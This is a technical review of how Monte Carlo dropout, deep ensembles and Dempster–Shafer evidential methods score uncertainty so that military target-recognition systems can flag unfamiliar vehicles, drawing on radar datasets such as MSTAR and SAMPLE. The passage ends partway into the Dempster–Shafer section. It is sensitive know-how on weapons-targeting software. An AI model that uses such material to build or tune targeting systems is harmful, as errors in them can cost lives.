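# Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks for flagging unfamiliar military targets

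## Unfamiliar targets and the scores meant to flag them

Automatic target recognition software labels objects in radar, infrared or optical images. A recogniser takes a small image of a vehicle and returns a type, such as T-72 tank or BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. Most recent recognisers are neural networks trained on labelled examples of a fixed list of types. If the image shows a type that is not on the list, a standard network still returns one of the listed labels, often with a high probability. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and evidential networks are three ways to attach an uncertainty score to each answer, so that the system can withhold a doubtful label or pass the image to a person.

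### Why softmax has no room for an eleventh vehicle

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The network's ten output values are all positive and add up to one, so any probability not assigned to "T-72" must go to the other nine labels. The most uncertain output possible is 0.1 for each label, but nothing in ordinary training makes the network produce it for a vehicle missing from the training data.

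Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because its output depends only on the differences between them. A logit of 6 for one class and 0 for the other nine gives that class a probability of 0.978, and so does a logit of 2 for one class and −4 for the other nine. If low logits for every class indicated that the vehicle matched nothing on the list, the softmax output would not show it.

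Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars. It may confidently call a dog a truck, because its training did not reward learning the features that set dogs apart. Softmax expresses doubt about which listed label fits, but not about whether any of them fits. Across 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, scores computed from the logits also accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

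*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains mathematically why overconfidence arises in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an image is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays in one region, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor, and softmax pushes the probability of a single class towards 1. Under a very mild condition, this happens for almost every starting image.

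Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note. In their measurements, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave its top class an average probability of 0.949 on test photographs from those classes, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class whose probability provably dominates those of the original classes as inputs move far away. This fixes the case covered by the theorem, but an unlisted tank looks much like a listed one, and neither the theorem nor the fix establishes how a network will classify it.

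Radar researchers describe the same difficulty with "confusers", vehicles that are not on the target list but may be mistaken for ones that are. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) names overconfidence on unseen targets as a main drawback of deep networks, because it makes the outputs for targets and confusers look alike.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

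Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. If clutter hides the details that distinguish a BTR-60 from a BTR-70, the two vehicles can produce nearly the same image, and more training images of that quality will not help a classifier tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and is usually defined as uncertainty that more training data should reduce. The standard example is an eleventh vehicle type shown to a classifier trained on ten.

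An uncertainty score that mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity will flag the wrong images. Li and colleagues tried to use uncertainty to separate unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones to which several labels could apply. The unfamiliar photograph scored higher than the ambiguous one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring epistemic uncertainty alone would avoid this mixing, and all three methods have been promoted on that ground. But Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty, as usually modelled, is doubt about which network parameters are right. That doubt shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though a vehicle missing from the training data remains just as unfamiliar. When they trained a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks on increasing numbers of images, its epistemic estimate became less useful for detecting other objects.

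The definition needs a caveat, because collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample in which all the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips, and a hidden bit decides the label at a second place. The uncertainty at the second place is epistemic, since knowing the bit would remove it. A single sample from there would reveal the bit, but no number of samples from the first place would. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. The uncertainty about the eleventh vehicle seems to be mostly of the second kind, since more images of the ten listed types may never teach a recogniser what it looks like.

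Some researchers would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the distinction is too coarse and has caused confusion. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps the terms, provided the writer states which resource could reduce the uncertainty, and adds that a model can be fully certain of a wrong prediction. The terms remain usable here if "more data" means data that include the missing vehicle.

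### New vehicles, new angles and simulated images

Two public datasets supply many of the military examples. Both contain synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a radar builds from echoes collected along a flight path. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dates from the 1990s. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 14,557 images with a resolution of 0.3 metres. The standard test covers ten types of target, including the T-72, the BMP-2, a bulldozer and a truck. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) lists 3,671 training images taken at 17° and 3,203 test images taken at 15°, so the recogniser is tested on targets seen from nearly the same angle as in training.

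SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) is smaller, with 1,345 public pairs. Each pair joins a measured MSTAR image to a simulated image of the same vehicle type. Some of its ten types, such as the T-72 and BMP-2, are also in the standard MSTAR test, but the American M1 and M60 tanks are not. Its makers wanted to study the gap between simulated and measured radar images, and took care to match the two. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio later added the remaining public MSTAR vehicles in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, and researchers can use these as confusers.

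Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. It includes semantic shift, where new classes appear, such as the eleventh vehicle, and covariate shift, where known classes look different. Covariate shift occurs, for example, when a recogniser trained on radar images taken from about 15° above the horizon is given an image of a T-72 taken from 30°, because the steeper angle shortens the vehicle's shadow. It also occurs when a recogniser trained on simulated images is used on measured ones. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of covariate shift with fifty networks trained on SAMPLE's simulated images. The networks' average accuracy was 79% on measured images at similar angles and 54% on measured images at 30°.

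OpenOOD, a public test suite for detectors of unfamiliar images, treats a known class in altered form as familiar, and a good recogniser should label it correctly (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5*). By that standard, flagging a known tank at a new angle is a false alarm. But an operator whose recogniser is wrong about half the time at 30° might well want the flag. Even so, the flag does not reliably indicate such errors. The outlier detector that Rainey and colleagues tried often rejected images that the networks labelled correctly.

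An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a different distribution than the training data. It is "near" if it resembles those data and "far" if it does not. For a radar recogniser, a vehicle type held out of MSTAR is near, and a handwritten digit or random noise is far. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, used this range of inputs. Results on far inputs are little guide to performance on confusers, which are near almost by definition. The boundary is also partly conventional. For their largest benchmark, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them, so near inputs in that benchmark are harder by construction.

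### Scores, thresholds and what the metrics count

Every method in this field computes an uncertainty score S(x) for image x and rejects the answer if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a chosen threshold. A simple score is one minus the highest softmax probability. Monte Carlo dropout instead uses the disagreement among repeated runs of one network, deep ensembles use the disagreement among several networks, and evidential networks use a shortage of evidence. Lowering the threshold flags more unfamiliar vehicles, but also more known ones.

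Researchers mostly report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging changes.

FPR95 is measured at a single threshold. Zhang and colleagues and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) use it for the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Other papers, including *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), use it for the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when 95% of familiar ones pass. The 60% figure from Li and colleagues is also of this second type. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera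 and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that these are different metrics under one name, and that some papers never state which they mean.

Accuracy on accepted answers is the share of correct labels among the images the system did not reject. It means little without coverage, the share of all images accepted, because a system can usually raise its accuracy by rejecting more. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the trade-off as a curve of error against coverage. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues prefer a summary metric that can be interpreted as the average risk of an undetected failure. Switching to this metric substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets.

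These numbers can be far from what concerns an operator, as an invented example shows. A sensor passes 1,000 detections to a recogniser, of which 960 are vehicles of known types and 40 are unfamiliar. The threshold flags 5% of the known vehicles and 60% of the unfamiliar detections.

| Invented example | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicles | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Unfamiliar vehicles | 24 | 16 | 40 |
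| All detections | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |

Two-thirds of the 72 flagged images show known vehicles. Another sixteen images show unfamiliar vehicles but are accepted, with labels that cannot be right. If the recogniser correctly labels 866 of the 912 known vehicles it accepts, its accuracy on all accepted images is 866/928, or 93.3%. On a test set without unfamiliar vehicles, it would have been 95.0%.

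The AUROC does not determine these counts. A detector with the 5% and 60% rates above can have an AUROC anywhere from 0.57 to 0.98, depending on how it behaves at other thresholds. Two detectors could also share an AUROC of 0.90 and each flag 5% of known vehicles, yet one could catch none of the 40 while the other caught 37. These are extreme cases. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC in the example would be a respectable 0.91 or so, but catching 38 of the 40 would mean flagging 384 known vehicles, an FPR95 of 0.40.

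The AUROC also does not depend on how rare unfamiliar vehicles are. If 4 in 1,000 vehicles were unfamiliar instead of 40, it would not change, but the same threshold would flag about 50 known vehicles for every two or three unfamiliar ones. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that the metric can look too optimistic in such conditions. The table also covers only vehicles that were detected. If the software that finds vehicles in a larger scene overlooks one, neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects the miss. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) documents this gap for object detectors.

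Results on real data can resemble the invented case. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set a threshold for one published detector so that it flagged 5% of familiar photographs, then kept it fixed, as a deployed system would have to. The detector missed 4% of the images in one unfamiliar dataset and 51% in another, where its AUROC was 0.90. This variation usually doesn't show up in benchmark results, because benchmarks allow a new threshold for each unfamiliar dataset.

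### What each kind of evidence can establish

The theorem on ReLU networks covers every network that meets its assumptions, including those not yet built, but no others. It also requires inputs brighter than any pixel can be.

Public benchmarks compare many methods under the same rules, on far more images than the military datasets offer. Zhang and colleagues keep separate validation classes so that nobody tunes a detector on the classes that will test it. These benchmarks can show that one method outranks another on everyday photographs, but only tests on military sensor data can show whether the ranking carries over to radar. Those tests are often easy. MSTAR vehicles sit in the centre of the image, most of the public images come from one location, and recognisers already reach about 99% accuracy on them, yet Liu and colleagues report that more than half of studies in the field still rely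 on the dataset. A method that lets confusers through under these conditions is unlikely to do better in deployment, so the tests are more useful for ruling methods out than for showing that they work.

Both sorts of test measure performance on inputs that nobody designed to defeat the score. Adversarial tests look for the worst case, where performance can be drastically lower. On a digit classifier, Hein and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.998 for random noise, but only 0.031 after they adjusted the noise to raise the network's confidence. A successful attack establishes a weakness, but a failed one doesn't rule out that a better attack might succeed.

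Measurements of time, memory and power are the most straightforward evidence. They don't show whether a score is right, but they can rule out a method. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) lists delay, along with ranking quality and false alarms, as a possible priority in choosing a detector. Flynn and colleagues trained 25 networks for each setting of their radar experiment, and a small drone might not have the power or time to run that many on every image.

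## How Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles measure disagreement

Many networks with different internal settings can fit the same training images equally well. Nearly all of ten such networks should correctly label an image of a listed T-72, because they learned from images like it. The training images do not determine how the networks will label an unlisted vehicle, so their labels may differ. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both use that disagreement as an uncertainty score, but they obtain the networks in different ways.

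### The average that nobody can compute

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinarily settles on one list of them, w. Bayesian model averaging uses every possible list, and gives more influence to those that better explain the training data D:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here p(y | x, w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to label y for image x. The second factor, p(w | D), is the posterior, the plausibility of those weights given the data D. By Bayes' rule, it equals p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(w) is the prior, the plausibility of the weights before observing any data.

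*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) treats ordinary training as the special case in which the whole posterior sits on a single set of weights. This does little harm if only one set plausibly fits the data. But with a deep network, many sets of weights typically fit the data about equally well, and the essay argues that even a crude approximation of the posterior is then better than a single set.

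Nobody can compute the integral for a deep network. It has one dimension per weight, and p(D) is itself an integral over all the weights. Trying only two values for each weight in a network with a million weights would mean 2^1,000,000 combinations, a number about 301,000 digits long. The weights also pass through many nonlinear layers, so no formula gives the answer directly. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods can draw sample weights from the posterior, but they are slow and scale poorly to large networks. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles instead average over a modest number of weight settings, w₁ to w_M:

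p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y | x, w_m)

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was developed to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a network fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. During training, the software randomly sets units in chosen layers to zero, each with a fixed probability called the dropout rate. It draws a new pattern of zeros, called a mask, for every image. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on.

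The software then runs the network T times on each new image, with a new mask each time. Each run produces a list of class probabilities. The average of the lists is the answer, and their spread gives the uncertainty score. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs to draw their graphs but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, applied this method to simulated images of landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets. They placed one dropout layer, with a rate of 0.1, before the network's final layer and ran 100 passes per image. They used the mean output as the prediction and the variance as the uncertainty score.

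The Bayesian justification treats each mask as a different setting of the weights, because zeroing a unit has the same effect as zeroing all the weights leading out of it. A layer of 100 units has 2^100 possible masks, all applied to the same trained weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights fits this family of settings to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of unknown functions. Averaging over masks then approximates the Bayesian integral. The family limits how accurate this approximation can be, and much of the later dispute concerns that limit.

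Their demonstrations were small. In one, they rotated an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For images in the middle of the sequence, the outputs for the competing digits overlapped across 100 passes, and the probability of a single digit could vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1. In this report's terms, the rotation is covariate shift, since a rotated 1 is still a 1.

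In another demonstration, networks extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide far beyond the training data. With dropout switched off, the network confidently predicted a senseless value. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted poorly, but with a wide spread. The spread kept growing with distance in networks with ReLU units, but levelled off in those with tanh units, whose output is bounded. How the score grows away from the training data therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of unit.

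The position of the dropout layer also affects what the score can detect. The digit and landmine networks both applied dropout only before the final layer, so every pass over an image computed the same features up to that point. If an unlisted tank produces the same features as a T-72, the predictions will have the same spread as for a real T-72, and the score cannot distinguish the two. Dropout in earlier layers can vary the features, but Lekhak and colleagues got higher accuracy from a single dropout layer than from several with high rates.

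### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several complete networks instead of perturbing one. The members share a design and a training set, but each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. Training uses a loss, such as the usual cross-entropy, that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The members' probabilities are then averaged with equal weight. The recommended default is five members. The members can also be trained on copies of the images altered slightly to raise the loss.

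Different random initial weights produce different networks because the training loss has many separate low points, and the initial weights influence which one a network reaches. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried to create variety by bootstrapping, which gives each member its own random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and the harm from training on fewer images outweighed any benefit. A standard deep ensemble therefore doesn't use bootstrapping, and all its disagreement comes from randomness in training.

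On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of wrong labels fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Most of the gain came from the first five networks, which helps because each added network requires as much computation as the first. In a test closer to the problem of unfamiliar targets, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters. The ensemble's uncertainty about the letters rose much faster with additional members than dropout's did with additional passes, and dropout still produced highly confident predictions for some letters.

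### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

Entropy turns a list of probabilities into one number that measures how undecided it is. For probabilities p₁ to p_K, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. For ten vehicle types, the maximum is 2.303 nats.

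For M members (or M dropout passes) with outputs p₁ to p_M and average output p̄, researchers compute three quantities:

- total uncertainty, or predictive entropy: H(p̄)
- mean member entropy: (1/M) Σ H(p_m)
- mutual information: H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used a decomposition of this sort to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The mean member entropy represents the aleatoric part, which is the uncertainty within each member's prediction. Mutual information represents the epistemic part, and is the average amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if one knew which member to believe. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all members give identical probabilities. With five members it cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.609 nats,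 however many classes there are.

A recogniser with two labels, "T-72" and "BMP-2", is enough to show how the quantities behave. The values are in nats.

| Answers of the three members | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| (0.5, 0.5) from all three | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) from all three | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

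In the first row the average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. The members' own entropies are 0.325, 0.325 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.448. The difference, 0.245, is the mutual information, which measures disagreement. The second row has the same average but no disagreement, as might happen with a badly obscured vehicle. Mutual information therefore distinguishes the two images even though their total entropy is the same.

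Mutual information can miss an unlisted vehicle. If the vehicle looks halfway between a T-72 and a BMP-2, all three members could answer (0.5, 0.5). Mutual information would then be zero because the members agree, and only total entropy would flag the vehicle. But a threshold on total entropy would also flag known vehicles that are hard to see.

Other implementations use slightly different calculations. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing each member's divergence from the average. This sum is the mutual information multiplied by the number of members, so both measures rank images in the same order. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) describes an ensemble that averages logits rather than probabilities. This can change the result considerably, because one very confident member can outweigh a less confident one. If one member gives "T-72" a probability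 of 0.999 and another gives it 0.3, averaging the probabilities yields 0.65, but averaging the logits yields 0.95.

### How members agree on a wrong label

The last row of the table is the most dangerous case for a target recogniser. If the image shows an unlisted tank, all three members are wrong, but the mutual information is zero, so no threshold above zero will catch the error. Total entropy does little better, because a threshold low enough to flag 0.199 would also flag every known vehicle that the ensemble recognises with 95% confidence. Adding members would give a more precise estimate of how much networks trained this way differ, but it would not help if they hardly differ on this image.

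Ensemble members can agree on an unfamiliar target because they all minimise the same loss on the same images, and that loss rewards only features that separate the listed types from each other. If a turret and a long gun separate the T-72 from everything else on the list, every member can come to rely on them, whatever its random starting weights. They will then all label an unlisted tank with those features a T-72. Members disagree only where they happened to learn different features, which standard training does not reward, and the new image matches some of those features but not others.

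Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this when they tested networks trained only on digits with images of letters. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more about letters that looked less like digits. This is the opposite of what military use needs, since the confusers that most resemble listed targets are the ones that most need flagging.

Shared pre-training makes agreement even more likely. Engineers with few images often fine-tune a network, which means they take one already trained on a large public collection and continue training it on their own data. Lekhak and colleagues did this for their landmine classifier. Zhou and colleagues explain that members fine-tuned from the same network tend to end up in the same region of low loss, and so lack the variety an ensemble needs. An ensemble of five such members takes as much computation as a deep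 ensemble but lacks most of its disagreement.

Ensemble members can also agree where they have no data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn by trial and error. If an agent has never received a reward, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, even in places the agent has never visited. To address this, they add a random network with fixed weights to each member and train only the rest, so that the sum of the two outputs fits the data. The members then agree on observed data, but their fixed networks can make their predictions differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, the procedure reproduces exact Bayesian inference when each member also trains on suitably perturbed data. The experiments used simulated control tasks and games, so they do not show that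 the method would distinguish two similar tanks.

### The dispute over dropout

A Bayesian posterior narrows as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that the spread across dropout masks does not have to. Duplicating every training example leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the spread also stay the same. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become more certain. The researchers call their lemma "somewhat contrived", but it exposes a real limitation of dropout, since nothing in the data sets its rate.

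The formula for a single logit shows the limitation more directly. Suppose dropout with rate r acts on the features h₁, h₂ and so on that feed the last layer, and wᵢ is the weight on feature i. Across masks, the variance of the logit is

r(1 − r) Σ (wᵢhᵢ)²

apart from a constant factor that some software applies. The number of training images does not appear. More images can reduce the spread only by changing the weights or the features, and the network still needs weights large enough to fit the data. The formula has another awkward consequence. An unlisted vehicle that activates the features only weakly gets a smaller spread in its logits than a familiar vehicle that activates them strongly, although its averaged probabilities may well be flatter.

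Yarin Gal, one of the inventors of Monte Carlo dropout, accepted much of this in *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), which calls the behaviour at a fixed rate a "degeneracy" and proposes learning the rate during training. The loss includes a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, and this term has less influence as the dataset grows. The paper tests the method on noisy points along a straight line. With ten points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic estimate had fallen. The spread therefore responds to data, but rates that high after 10,000 examples of a straight line suggest that it responds slowly in a large network. Most users of Monte Carlo dropout who pick a rate by hand, as Lekhak and colleagues did, don't get this adjustment.

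A spread that fails to narrow may matter less for rejecting unfamiliar targets than for an agent deciding what to explore. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank images, so it doesn't change if every spread is too wide by the same factor. A spread that fails to widen for unfamiliar targets is a more serious problem.

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, tested dropout by fitting a curve to twenty noisy points with a gap in the middle, where a good method should be uncertain. Dropout gave strange extrapolations inside the gap and almost no uncertainty where there were data. They suggested that dropout only perturbs a single fitted network locally, whereas separately trained networks can settle on different curves. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) also warns that dropout can produce many models that are almost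 all the same. In its tests on four Atari games, an agent guided by dropout scored worse than one that explored by simple random moves.

Foong and three co-authors (2019) proved that, in some simple cases, Monte Carlo dropout in a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot both fit the data confidently and become more uncertain between two well-separated clusters of data. An unlisted vehicle with some features of a tank and some of a troop carrier could fall in such a gap. The proof does not cover the deeper networks that recognisers use, but it shows that dropout's uncertainty does not always rise away from the training data.

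Some critics conclude that dropout is an ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this interpretation more plausible when the dropout rate is not tuned to the data, because any sensible approximation of a posterior has to depend on the data. *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning* (2018) draws a related distinction between dropout, which gives all patterns of active units equal weight, and Bayesian averaging, which weights each pattern by its posterior probability.

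### The dispute over ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and gradually shifts its weight to the best one. An ensemble combines models to make a stronger one, which can work better if none of them is true. Its equal weights fit this description, and so does its response to repeated data. Duplicating every training image would leave the average loss unchanged, as with dropout, so members trained for the same number of steps would disagree about as much as before.

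Researchers who favour a Bayesian reading reply that the members are good samples from the posterior. Separately trained networks reach different low points of the loss, each in a region of high posterior probability. The ensemble therefore replaces the posterior with M equal spikes, where ordinary training uses one. This approximates the integral only roughly, but *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* argues that several points should still be better than one. The reply does not explain why random training should reach those regions in proportion to their posterior probability.

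Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, took a frequentist approach, which measures uncertainty by how much an estimate would change if one repeated the whole procedure. They proved that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, an uncertainty estimate from bootstrapped training sets approaches the Bayesian mutual information. They then split that estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to randomness in training. A deep ensemble can measure only the second part, because its members all use the same data.

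To compare the parts, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 resampled versions of a dataset, or ten on each of ten for ImageNet. Training randomness contributed more than resampling in all four tasks. Resampling contributed 0.11 times as much as training randomness for CIFAR-10, 0.30 times for ImageNet, 0.37 for news articles and 0.66 for skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered the part due to training randomness well, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across test items. This is a reason to use ensembles that doesn't depend on treating their members as posterior samples.

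The skin-lesion result is the most relevant here because that dataset had only 900 training images, far fewer than the others. Military datasets are often small too, so an ensemble may miss more of the uncertainty on them than it did on CIFAR-10. This comparison is tentative because the tasks also used different networks and training methods.

*Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems* (Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues, 2023), a study at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reports less favourable results. The researchers generated 100 datasets from a two-class simulator, so they knew the true class probability at every point. They then used each method to produce intervals that should contain the true probability 90% of the time. Intervals from MCMC, the method closest to the exact posterior, contained it 91% of the time,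 and those from bootstrapped networks slightly less than 90%. Deep ensembles fell far short, and Monte Carlo dropout also missed the 90% target. Yet the ensembles' average confidence matched their accuracy about as well as MCMC's did, so comparing only confidence with accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Bootstrapping did better than ensembling in that study, although Jain and Bates found that resampling usually adds little. Network size may explain the difference. The Sandia networks had just two hidden layers of ten units, and such small networks may vary less from one training run to the next than the large ones that Jain and Bates used. Ries and colleagues looked for hidden green discs in a simulated hyperspectral image, which records hundreds of wavelengths per pixel. MCMC could classify 81% of the pixels with high confidence, compared with 74% for dropout and 71% for the ensemble.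 In a test scene of more than 1.5 million pixels, the gap between MCMC and the ensemble was about 150,000 pixels.

Even a perfect Bayesian average would not guarantee that unfamiliar vehicles get high scores. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that exact averaging need not be robust when the data change, and a formula from Jain and Bates makes the problem concrete. With n training images, under their assumptions, the exact mutual information is approximately

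(1/2n) Σ σ_k² / p_k

where p_k is the true probability of class k and σ_k²/n is roughly the variance of the predicted probability across plausible weights. The formula applies to any test image, so the score for an unlisted tank would also fall towards zero as images of the listed types accumulated. This is the shrinkage to which Li and colleagues objected.

The derivation assumes that one setting of the weights describes the data correctly and that the data can identify it. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions look tenuous for deep networks. In a real network, more than one setting of the weights can fit the images of the listed vehicles, however many images there are. Disagreement can flag an unlisted vehicle only if networks with those different settings label it differently.

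## Dempster–Shafer theory in military sensor fusion

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles compute an uncertainty score from the spread of several predictions. An evidential network makes one prediction and assigns part of its weight to uncertainty instead of to any class. This idea comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining incomplete evidence that defence engineers adopted in the 1980s to merge reports from different sensors.

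### Belief on sets of answers

Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, considered evidence that fits several answers. Such evidence yields a lower and an upper probability for each set of answers, and Dempster gave a rule for combining evidence from different sources. Glenn Shafer developed this into a general theory of belief in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976).

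Dempster–Shafer theory starts from a frame of discernment, a set of mutually exclusive answers such as {tank, truck, troop carrier}. A mass function spreads a total of 1 over subsets of the frame. Mass on {tank} supports that answer alone. Mass on {tank, troop carrier} supports "one of these two" without dividing the support between them, which suits a sensor that can detect tracks but not a turret. Mass on the whole frame represents ignorance, since it favours no answer. Ordinary probabilities are the special case in which all the mass is on single answers.

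Two sums describe the support for any set of answers X:

- belief, bel(X): the total mass on non-empty sets that lie entirely inside X
- plausibility, pl(X): the total mass on sets that share at least one answer with X

Suppose a radar assigns a mass of 0.6 to tank and the remaining 0.4 to the whole frame. Belief in tank is 0.6 and its plausibility is 1, because nothing in the report counts against a tank. Belief in truck is 0 and its plausibility is 0.4.

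The 0.4 is uncommitted belief, not a 40% chance that the vehicle is something other than a tank. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, explains such numbers with the example of a witness who is reliable with probability p. The testimony justifies belief p in the reported event and leaves 1 − p uncommitted, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

Researchers disagree about whether the interval from 0.6 to 1 gives bounds on a probability. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (El-Mahassni and White, 2015), an Australian defence report, allows belief and plausibility to be read as lower and upper bounds. Shafer regards a theory built on such bounds as different from Dempster–Shafer theory. An operator should therefore not assume that between 60% and 100% of vehicles with this radar report are tanks.

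### Dempster's rule

An infrared sensor observing the same vehicle assigns a mass of 0.5 to truck and the other 0.5 to the whole frame. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one sensor by each mass from the other and assigns each product to the answers the two sets share.

| | Infrared: truck, 0.5 | Infrared: whole frame, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: tank, 0.6 | nothing in common, 0.30 | tank, 0.30 |
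| Radar: whole frame, 0.4 | truck, 0.20 | whole frame, 0.20 |

"Tank" and "truck" have no answer in common, so their product of 0.30 is the conflict, written κ. The rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − κ, here 0.70:

m(X) = Σ m₁(Y) m₂(Z) / (1 − κ), summed over all pairs Y and Z whose common part is X

The fused masses are 0.43 for tank, 0.29 for truck and 0.29 for the whole frame, after rounding. The plausibility of tank falls from 1 to 0.71. If the infrared sensor had put its 0.5 on tank instead, there would have been no conflict, and belief in tank would have risen to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

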